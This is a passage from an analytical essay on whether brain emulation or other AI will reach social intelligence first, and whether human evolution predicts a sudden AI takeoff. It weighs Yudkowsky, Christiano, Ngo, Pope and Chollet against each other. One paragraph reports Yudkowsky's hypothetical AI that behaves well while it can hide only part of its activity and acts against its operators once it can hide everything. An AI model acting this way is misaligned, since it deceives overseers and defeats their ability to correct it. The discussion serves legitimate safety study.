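| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 |

The largest supercomputers can now do about 10^18 operations per second, which puts the first level within reach, but the third would need ten million times as much computing power. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic cited in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, thinks the project is infeasible because a simulation would have to track individual molecules.

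For social intelligence, the important question is where a brain stores its memories of other people and the habits that make up a personality. Most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of the synapses. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes up with old memories intact, so those memories must depend on something that persists without that activity. While a mouse sleeps, a small part of its hippocampus replays a meeting with another mouse. Azahara Oliva and colleagues (2020) found that when they disrupted this replay, the animal later failed to recognise the mouse it had met.

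Some evidence suggests that personality depends on wiring too. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in habits such as how straight they walk towards an object, and Gerit Linneweber and colleagues (2020) could predict this habit from how asymmetrical certain visual neurons were. But this habit is far simpler than a person's sense of humour, so the finding may not extend to human personality. Mood and sociability also depend on chemicals that spread through the brain, which a map of synapses leaves out.

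In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% agreed that connections and their strengths are the main basis of long-term memory, but respondents did not agree on which physical features matter. The median respondent put the chance that anyone could extract memories from a static map of a preserved brain at around 40%. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider it an open question how much detail is necessary, and they expect experiments on small animals to answer it.

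### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, is the result of the third step, but an emulation needs all six. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing its 302 neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens. But nobody has yet built a simulated worm that does everything a real one does.

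OpenWorm's volunteers have been trying to simulate a worm since 2011. Their worm can crawl, but it doesn't yet follow smells, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. It includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its developers had to adjust the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings from living worms. The wiring diagram didn't show how strong each synapse was, and it didn't always show whether a synapse excited or inhibited the next cell.

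The worm's connectome also didn't show all the ways its neurons affect each other. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the neurons one at a time and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the connectome, because many neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The wiring also varies, and 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Both worms still show typical worm behavior, so much of the detail must be unimportant, but we can't tell from the wiring diagram which details to ignore.

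Recordings of brain activity could supply what is missing, but it would take a lot of them. Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from these results and estimate that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

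An article accompanying the State of Brain Emulation Report acknowledges the objection that with "still no convincing digital worm" there is little hope of emulating anything bigger. One reason for the failure is that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The worm may also be unusually hard to simulate from its wiring, because many of its neurons vary their voltage smoothly, whereas ours fire in pulses, and it relies heavily on chemicals that drift between cells. A larger brain could be easier.

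### The fly that can eat but can't learn

The fruit fly has given much better results than the worm. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, after 33 person-years of checking. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation the same year, using the leaky model of a neuron. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome, and used predictions of each neuron's chemistry to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only number left to adjust was the strength of a single synapse, which they kept the same throughout the brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends its mouthparts. The model made 164 predictions that could be compared with experiments, mainly about feeding and grooming, and 91% of them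 were right.

This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring explains most of how some reflexes work. But the simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and the synapses never change. A real male fly remembers being rejected by a female and courts less afterwards, which the model couldn't do.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected this model to a virtual body that walks, eats and grooms itself. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes its co-founder as saying that this closed "the loop from perception to action" for the first time in a whole-brain emulation. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the program turns events such as touching food into currents in the fly's sensory neurons, then reads a handful of output neurons,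 and repeats this every 15 milliseconds. Two types of output neuron control turning, another sets the forward speed and another extends the mouthparts. FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so other software has to work out how the legs should move when the brain signals a turn. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published the brain model but not its connection to the body, so outsiders couldn't check that connection at first.

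A newer map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Janelia Research Campus and Google published it in September 2026, with more than 300 million connections from a male fly, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Within days, people were posting videos of simulated flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations didn't run the full loop from senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had practised one song, couldn't play others and hardly used its eyes.

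We learn little from these demonstrations about how flies treat one another. To study that, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues (2024) filmed 459 courting pairs. In some of the males, they had switched off one of 23 types of visual neuron. They then trained a neural network to predict how a male would move and sing from what he could see. Whenever they trained it on a male with one type switched off, they switched off the matching unit in the network. The network's units responded somewhat like the real neurons, with a correlation of 35%, although it was not trained on recordings from them. So the best of these models of a social behaviour came mainly from watching flies, and to a lesser extent from switching off some of their neurons.

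### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium published the map in 2025, and it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A year earlier, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of a similar volume of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy.

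A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres, about 1.2 million times that of the one-cubic-millimetre human sample, so the table multiplies everything by 1.2 million. The microscope is one of the fastest available. It has 91 beams and images a realistic average of 200 million points per second, each a cube 10 nanometres across. A person-year is 2,000 hours.

| Requirement | One cubic millimetre | Multiplied by 1.2 million |
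|---|---|---|
| Image data | 1.4 petabytes | 1.7 zettabytes |
| Time on one microscope | 58 days | 190,000 years |
| Neurons | 16,000 | 19 billion |
| Checking, at 3.5 hours per neuron | 28 person-years | 34 million person-years |

Simple multiplication goes wrong in the third row because the cerebellum packs 69 billion small neurons into a tenth of the brain's volume. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons in total, and checking them all at three and a half hours each would take 150 million person-years.

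The data would be the easiest part. Existing methods can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes. Scanning would take 19,000 of these microscopes ten years, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes. The checking depends on how well AI can do it. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues reported that their program PATHFINDER made people 84 times as productive at correcting mouse neurons. If it worked equally well on human tissue, checking would take 1.8 million person-years instead of 150 million, which is still about 55,000 times what the FlyWire brain took.

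Cost estimates vary widely for the same reason. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, recalls a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a whole mouse brain of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, for checking. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the total cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 for the worm in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, and gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The human budget is plausible only if the cost does fall to about $1 per neuron, since at $100 per neuron a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion.

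These costs cover only the wiring diagram. According to the same summary, a full emulation project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a bee, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and such emulations could arrive within the decade. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. That looks very optimistic, because the most ambitious mapping projects under way aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse's brain.

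Computing power is a smaller problem than data. Wenlian Lu and colleagues have run a network of 86 billion simulated neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. But they estimated its connections from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so the network doesn't copy any particular person's brain. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It built a detailed model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, but had to guess which neurons were connected from how close their branches were.

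### Which would come first?

One reason to expect brain emulation before other human-level AI is that minds are intricate. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson argues that useful tools usually depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. If social intelligence is similar, with separate tricks for reading faces, keeping track of favours and knowing when to stop talking, designers could take centuries to find them all. A copy of a brain would include these tricks even if nobody had noticed them. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which emulations come first.

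The argument assumes that the parts of a brain are much easier to understand than the whole, just as a person can copy out a novel in a language she doesn't know if she can recognise the letters. The fly's feeding circuits suggest that neuroscientists can already recognise many of the parts, but the worm suggests that they are still missing some that affect what the brain does.

To emulate a brain, researchers must learn how its synapses change with experience. That knowledge could also produce a different kind of AI before anyone completes an emulation, because researchers could put the same learning rule into an artificial network without waiting to scan the brain's other 1.2 million cubic millimetres. This would be especially quick if Byrnes is right that one learning algorithm runs throughout the cortex, because a single cubic millimetre would then contain many copies of it. IARPA, the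 research arm of an American intelligence agency, had a similar aim when it funded the mouse map through MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). It wanted better machine-learning algorithms.

An AI that copies only part of the brain might not be very sociable. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* warns that an AI based on only a few insights from the brain could be very unlike a human. A company that copied only the cortex's learning rule would leave out the social drives that Byrnes places in deeper structures, while an emulation of the whole brain would include them. This is a reason to prefer emulation, but it doesn't make emulation any quicker to achieve.

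So far, knowledge of the brain's wiring has contributed little to the leading AI systems, which gained their social skills by copying human output instead. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or know that it didn't. They call the diary model a simulation because it reproduces the writer's output without its causes inside the brain.

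The difference between copying someone's brain and imitating their writing matters enormously in a friendship, but often hardly matters in a conversation with a stranger. A model trained on the writing of millions of people also has far more to learn from than a diary. Language models can already persuade strangers better than most people can, and no one had to scan a brain or list the techniques involved to build them. Supporters of emulation may well be right that social intelligence is too intricate to design, but it can also be copied from text, which has turned out to be much easier than copying brain tissue.

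Expert opinion on emulation was divided even before this happened. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes a survey that asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI researchers chose whole-brain emulation, but 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The reading group's summary of Bostrom puts the necessary technologies very roughly at mid-century, and the Allen Institute says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected one around 2125. Researchers now have to ask whether emulations could arrive early enough to make the development of superintelligence any safer, a question that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines.

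On these estimates, very capable AI will probably come before brain emulation, unless AI progress slows down a lot or governments stop it. One reason for this order is that brain mapping already depends on AI. For the male fly, one Google model filled in the gaps between blocks of tissue and another traced the neurons. Better AI would speed up the tracing and might help researchers work out how the synapses behave. Emulation could then arrive much sooner than the neuroscientists expect, but other AI could still become socially intelligent first.

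## Does the rise of humans predict a sudden jump in AI?

Whichever kind of AI becomes socially intelligent first, the change could be gradual or very sudden, and our own species is the only precedent. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have a similar structure, and the two lineages split only about six million years ago. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon and now largely determine where chimpanzees survive. If a small difference between brains had such a large effect, a small improvement to an AI might too.

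This is a single case, and people who largely agree about what happened draw opposite conclusions from it.

### What changed in the human brain

In the simplest version of the argument, making an ape's brain four times bigger is enough to produce a human. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, rejects this version, although he expects sudden progress in AI. He points out that the size of an organ can change quickly under selection. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. Most of the difference must therefore lie in how the brain works. Language models are also evidence against the size version. Training GPT-4 took roughly sixty times as much computation as training GPT-3, which amounts to three fourfold increases. GPT-4 was much better, but few people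 would compare the improvement to three successive leaps from ape to human.

Yudkowsky concludes more narrowly from brain size that intelligence didn't run into sharply diminishing returns on the way from ape to human, and that large gains didn't need exponentially more hardware. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as people may spend more on lighting in total when it gets cheaper. Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns were.

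Yudkowsky's main argument, which he returned to in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), is that small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain design can give it abilities in many fields at once. He reasons that natural selection adds genes slowly, so humans can't have very many that chimpanzees lack. Those genes spread because they helped people make hand axes and water pouches and outwit one another. But the same brains could later build a nuclear power plant, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that none of our distant ancestors practised.

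Byrnes uses nearly the same facts to argue that a general learning algorithm can be simple. Yudkowsky adds that its effects can appear suddenly, because a design that falls just short may get hardly any of the benefit. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain's design but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

A small change can cause a sudden jump if it crosses a threshold. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive after a delay. Increasing k by only about 0.6% would have brought it to 1.0006 without counting the delayed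 neutrons, and the output would then have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI that improves itself, k would stand for how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky says the reactor is an illustration, not evidence that minds behave the same way.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defends what he calls a slow takeoff, though it is slow only compared with the one Yudkowsky expects. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

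Christiano thinks that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. An ape's chances of reproducing depended very little on doing science or building up knowledge, and an individual gains hardly anything by passing knowledge to the next generation. A simple change that would have made apes much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once evolution did select for these abilities, progress looked abrupt. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. They should find the simple improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

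Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He agrees that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability, but not that it will therefore be smooth. He thinks Christiano treats smoothness as the default. Useful things often have predecessors that contain nearly all the same ideas and achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky knows of no cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

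In one of his examples, an AI wants something its operators would forbid. It behaves well while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, because it expects them to catch it, and it acts once it can hide everything. The AI's social skill, deception, may have improved smoothly, but the operators see a well-behaved system one day and a disaster the next. This is a good reason to expect some sudden changes in behaviour, and it doesn't depend on comparing humans with chimpanzees.

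Christiano is only partly right that developers aim directly at useful skills. Much of a language model's skill at explaining, arguing and persuading is a by-product of learning to predict text, as rocketry was a by-product of human evolution. But companies test each new model on hundreds of tasks and try to sell it, so they are unlikely to overlook a valuable by-product for long. Language models' abilities in these areas have also mostly grown over several generations so far, instead of appearing fully formed.

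### Could apes have had culture sooner?

Christiano's reply depends on two claims, which Ngo (2020) examines separately in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually make all the simple but powerful changes to AI that are available. Ngo, an AI researcher, gives the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%, but warns that both figures are very rough.

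For the first claim, he considers why no other animal has anything like our language or teaching:

| Possible main reason | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until a species has other abilities | 40% | Usefulness could jump once those abilities are in place |
| Culture would have been useful, but selection didn't directly favour it | 45% | Developers who aim for it could progress steadily |
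| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire without other abilities | 15% | New skills could come quickly once the others are in place |

Copying errors make the first reason plausible. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, counting the one that fails. That is ten attempts at 90% accuracy and twenty at 95%. A slightly better copier can therefore preserve a skill for twice as long, which gives others more time to improve it. Muthukrishna's simulated animals also needed accurate copying before their culture began to grow rapidly.

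The second reason fits Christiano's view best. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners need some protection against lies, so selection on individuals may not favour it. Ngo objects that animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. He still gives this reason the highest probability, because he can imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills. Apes raised by people offer some support for both sides. Kanzi's grasp of speech suggests that some of the capacity was already there, but he never came close to using full sentences.

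On the second claim, Ngo thinks that AI researchers can overlook important ideas, much as evolution did. They neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone studying chimpanzees, with no example of culture to go by, would have predicted how much culture could help them. Computers keep getting faster while researchers overlook an idea. If good ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, an idea that comes late will cause a bigger jump than it would have caused earlier. If one can replace the other, growing computing power will keep progress steadier between ideas. Ngo leans towards the first possibility for modern AI, but says he is very uncertain.

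A commenter pointed out that if Christiano's reply needs both claims, it has only a 15% chance of being right (0.5 × 0.3, if the claims are independent), and wondered why Ngo hadn't moved further towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was assessing an objection to an objection to one piece of support for the original argument, and that it was easy to be arguing about the wrong thing after so many steps. That seems sensible, since a failed objection to fast takeoff is not evidence that takeoff will be fast.

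Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo that the first claim is obviously true, because humans did evolve from chimpanzee-like creatures. In his view, the target of selection matters, not how clever the selector is. Evolution selected for having offspring, which culture didn't quickly help with, while developers select for usefulness, which culture does help with. Even if developers were no cleverer than evolution, he would expect steady progress as long as they kept judging AI by how useful it was. He compared this to studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra unusually quickly. A graph of his algebra skills would show a sudden leap only because he had been working on something else before.

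Ngo suggested a cleaner test, in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah would expect gradual progress, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a sudden jump like the one humans made. The work on artificial agents is a very small version of this experiment. Ndousse's team set out to produce social learning and needed only one project to do it. This mildly supports Shah's view, although the researchers knew exactly what they wanted, unlike most developers of general AI.

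### Culture as an argument for both sides

Toddlers and chimpanzees did about equally well on Herrmann's physical tasks, which suggests that humans owe much of their success to learning from others. People on both sides of the takeoff debate use this explanation.

The rise of humans suggests a slow takeoff if the important step was getting any accumulated knowledge at all. Our ancestors went from almost none to some, and no AI can repeat that step, because language models are trained on human knowledge from the start. An AI that learned from others slightly better than we do would then be one more contributor to an economy of billions of people. Yudkowsky sets out this argument against his own view in some detail. He notes that the more we credit the Moon landing to writing and large populations, the less we can credit it to individual brains, and the less reason we have to expect similar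 gains from a better brain.

He replies that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. We pass on knowledge by talking, which is slow and loses a great deal, whereas AIs might copy whole skills from one to another. His imagined opponent points out that the first 1% of sharing could be worth more than the other 99%. A crude way to compare groups is to multiply the number of thinkers by the share of their knowledge that they pool. By this measure, a thousand thinkers who pool 1% score 10, while a hundred million who pool nothing score zero. If the thousand pool everything, their score rises to only 1,000, far below the million scored by a hundred million thinkers who pool 1%.

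The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that there are only a thousand AIs. Ten million copies that pooled everything would score ten million, which is higher than the hundred million people's score. Yudkowsky also mentions the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, long after people had begun to accumulate knowledge. That is hard to explain if nearly all the benefit of accumulating knowledge comes at the start.

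The cultural explanation supports predictions of a fast takeoff if some threshold in learning from others still lies ahead, or if an AI can take in all existing knowledge at once. Language models are a partial test of the second possibility, and their abilities grew quickly, but over years. They don't reliably add to that knowledge, though, because what a model works out in one conversation is usually lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it. An AI that could reliably keep what it learned and pass it on to every copy might cross a threshold that today's models haven't.

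### Learning that dies with the learner

Some AI safety researchers use the phrase "sharp left turn" for a point when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. They often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the jump in human abilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

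Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and selection changes those very slowly. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one. If each adjustment is worth as much as a step of evolution and culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge still builds up about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes. Pope thinks that individual brains improved smoothly all along, and that progress sped up sharply when people began to pass on what they had learned.

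AI developers don't waste learning this way. They put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result. They do train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of the old work would add little. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other car makers shouldn't worry about their own cars as a result.

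One weakness in this argument is that apes raised by people had access to human culture but could use very little of it. Something about human brains had to change before knowledge could accumulate. An imagined objector in Yudkowsky's discussion says that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Pope may be right that the necessary changes came gradually, but he offers no evidence from fossils or experiments. If one of those changes came late and made a large difference by itself, Yudkowsky's claim of a bump and a lump would still hold.

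AI also loses more of what it learns than Pope allows. A company's models may solve the same problem in a thousand separate conversations and keep none of the solutions. If someone found a way to pool them, the result would resemble the arrival of culture. The jump would probably be much smaller than ours, because a language model's training already includes trillions of corrections, whereas evolution took only one step per generation. But even a tenfold acceleration, far short of 100,000-fold, would be dramatic.

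Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs began to contribute more to AI research than people do, or if they learned to seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, since researchers can experiment with early versions. His argument removes one reason to expect a sudden jump but doesn't show that AI progress will be gradual.

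### Brains or civilisations?

Pope still treats the individual brain as the thing that learns. Chollet goes further in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence is situational, always depending on a particular body, environment and set of problems, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation's books, tools and institutions. On this view, a superhuman brain would achieve no more in today's world than a clever person does. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) responds almost paragraph by paragraph.

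Chollet's most abstract argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replies with an example about predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

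Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. A program that always predicts a 73% chance of heads does slightly better if that is the coin's true bias, but Laplace's rule adapts to a coin with any bias. A person is more general still, because she notices if heads and tails strictly alternate, while the rule goes on predicting about 50%. None of them would beat chance across every conceivable sequence, since most sequences have no pattern. But our world is full of patterns, so Yudkowsky is right that some learners are more general than others.

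The other exchanges are closer to the subject of social intelligence:

| Chollet's argument | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. | The visual cortex also needs light to develop, because our genes could always rely on light being there. This doesn't show how much information the surroundings supply, or that an engineer couldn't build it in. |
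| People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. | The cleverest people have ordinary human brains with small variations. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets either. |
| Civilisation will build superhuman AI, and no single mind could do the same alone. | Human civilisation spent centuries on Go, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it in three days. |
| Science improves itself, but it progresses only linearly because of bottlenecks. | The world economy has grown exponentially. Recent science may be slow because people organise it badly. |

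The reply about the visual cortex is also a reason for caution about the Romanian orphanages. Children may need company because humans evolved with it reliably present, not because it supplies an enormous amount of information. But this doesn't show that the amount is small.

Yudkowsky argues that people pool their intelligence badly, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who discussed their moves online. Chollet could answer that Kasparov did not win through his own intelligence alone, since he had learned from generations of other players. The game fits either view, because it shows that one person who has learned from a culture can beat a large group.

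Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why Chollet's arguments wouldn't also prove that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees. This is a fair question and probably the safest use of the comparison with apes. The comparison shows that a huge gap in ability is possible, which Chollet's arguments seem to deny, but it can't show that AI will cross such a gap quickly. Yudkowsky says he is only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

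The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between them in a blog post about Chollet's essay. He agrees that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential, but he thinks scientific progress is accelerating because scientists use each advance to make the next. He thinks simulating many average people at high speed would accelerate discovery, though he expects better tools to accelerate it more. If he is right, a civilisation can improve itself at an increasing rate without any single mind far surpassing the rest.

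### Can a mind learn faster than it gathers data?

Yudkowsky's reply repeatedly cites AlphaGo Zero as proof that a program can do without centuries of human experience. *Limits to Learning* explains that Go is a special case because the program could produce as many games as it needed by playing itself, and every game was a perfectly accurate sample of Go. Most of the world can't be learned this way. A mind has to observe people or proteins to learn how they behave, and if it attempts something nobody has done before, it will probably fail conspicuously a few times first. The essay adds that an AI rewriting its own code would also have to learn by trial and error, and that some of the errors could destroy it.

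Its evidence includes scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and its training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the average prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose D is 100 billion. The last term then stays at 0.34 however large the model becomes, so the error can't fall below 2.03. A model with only ten billion parameters reaches the same error if it trains on a trillion tokens. Later researchers have disputed the exact constants, but a bigger model still can't make up for missing data indefinitely.

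The constants describe a particular type of network and way of training it, but *Limits to Learning* treats the limit as one on every mind. In the BabyLM contests, better designs learned more from the same number of words. Nobody knows how much more a really good algorithm could learn from the data already collected.

The essay also claims that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, and that humans have a stronger urge to imitate. In the comments, its author estimates that a chimpanzee's brain has about 33 trillion synapses, while ChatGPT has at most a trillion connections, and argues that a chimpanzee should therefore be able to read and write as well as ChatGPT if someone found the right training method. This argument is weak because having many connections doesn't mean that experience can set them suitably, as the attempts to raise apes among people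 suggest.

The claim about data is more convincing, and Yudkowsky accepts part of it. He concedes that faster thinkers wouldn't help much in particle physics or astronomy, where researchers wait years for expensive instruments. Mathematics, by contrast, needs almost nothing but thought. He suspects that most fields are closer to mathematics than they look, because most laboratories shut down overnight while their researchers sleep, and they wouldn't if equipment limited their progress.

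Social intelligence is somewhere in between, because an AI can have many conversations at once but can't make the other person in each one go faster. A million simultaneous ten-minute conversations contain about 19 years of talk, and a system that could learn from all of them would gain more conversational experience in an afternoon than anyone has in a lifetime. It would quickly learn which jokes people laugh at, but learning which promises they keep would take much longer, since having more conversations at once doesn't shorten a ten-year friendship.

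*Limits to Learning* still warns that large groups of AIs could develop their own culture, and that people might come to depend on them too heavily to reverse course. It expects this danger to grow slowly through trial and error by many agents, rather than arrive with one machine that suddenly becomes brilliant.

### The premise behind each inference

Each side could be right about human evolution and still be wrong about AI, because each prediction needs a further premise:

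| Inference | Premise it depends on |
|---|---|
| Humans rose suddenly, so AI may too (Yudkowsky) | AI designs include small changes that open up many fields at once, and designs that fall just short of them are much less useful. |
| Developers aim for usefulness, so progress will be fairly steady (Christiano and Shah) | Developers can recognise and train the abilities that will matter most before those abilities pay off. |
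| Humans succeeded through culture, so AI will not repeat the jump | Most of the benefit came from sharing any knowledge at all, and sharing it faster or more completely adds much less. |
| Humans succeeded through culture, so AI could jump suddenly | AI still has an important threshold to cross in learning from others or in passing on what it learns. |
| Evolution gives no evidence of a sudden jump in AI (Pope) | The loss of learning at death explains nearly all of the human jump, and AI development has no comparable waste. |
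| A single superhuman mind would achieve little alone (Chollet) | An AI would depend on human tools and institutions about as much as a person does. |
| Any mind must learn slowly from the world (*Limits to Learning*) | The data that matter can't be collected quickly or in parallel, and better algorithms can't get much more out of existing data. |

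## How fast and how concentrated takeoff would be on each route

The comparison with apes can't settle how fast AI would improve, partly because the speed depends on how the AI gets its abilities. A program that learns as a child does, a language model, a crowd of agents and a copied brain would run into different obstacles. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a simple relation that helps to compare them:

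rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

Effort is the skilled work of improving a system, whether people or AIs do it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so a given effort achieves less when recalcitrance is higher. We can measure recalcitrance only by seeing how much progress the effort brings, so we can't predict anything from this relation alone. But it shows that takeoff could be fast either because someone put in far more effort or because the system became easier to improve.

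This example uses invented numbers. A typical human researcher's ability is level 1. AIs start at that level and do all the research on their own improvement, so effort always equals their level. Recalcitrance starts at 2, so they initially gain half a level a year. Recalcitrance could then fall as they improve (2 divided by their level), stay at 2, or rise (2 times their level). In the last column, people do the research instead, and effort stays at 1.

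| Recalcitrance | Level 1 to 2 | Level 5 to 10 | Level of a rival six months behind when the leader reaches 10 | Level 1 to 10 with effort fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 1 year | 10 weeks | 2.9 | 4.6 years |
| Stays the same | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 7.8 | 18 years |
| Rises | 2 years | 10 years | 9.8 | 99 years |

The cases look similar during the first doubling, but the last doubling takes about fifty times as long when recalcitrance rises as when it falls. A six-month lead gives almost no advantage in the slow case and more than a threefold advantage in the fast one. So a fast takeoff also tends to be concentrated, unless rivals can copy the leader.

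Hanson thinks rivals can usually copy a leader's innovations. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far a leader gets ahead, including how much depends on a few crucial design choices and how easily rivals learn about them. He argued that humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions, while farmers and factory owners, who could copy one another, gained far smaller leads. Yudkowsky wanted to add another factor to the list, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, which he thought explained most of the human lead.

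Bostrom's relation also leaves out delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole process of developing AI, including the people, and tracks how long an improvement takes to make the next round of research more productive. If each round multiplied ability by 1.5, ability would grow 1.5-fold in a year with yearly rounds and about 130-fold with monthly rounds.

### A compact seed

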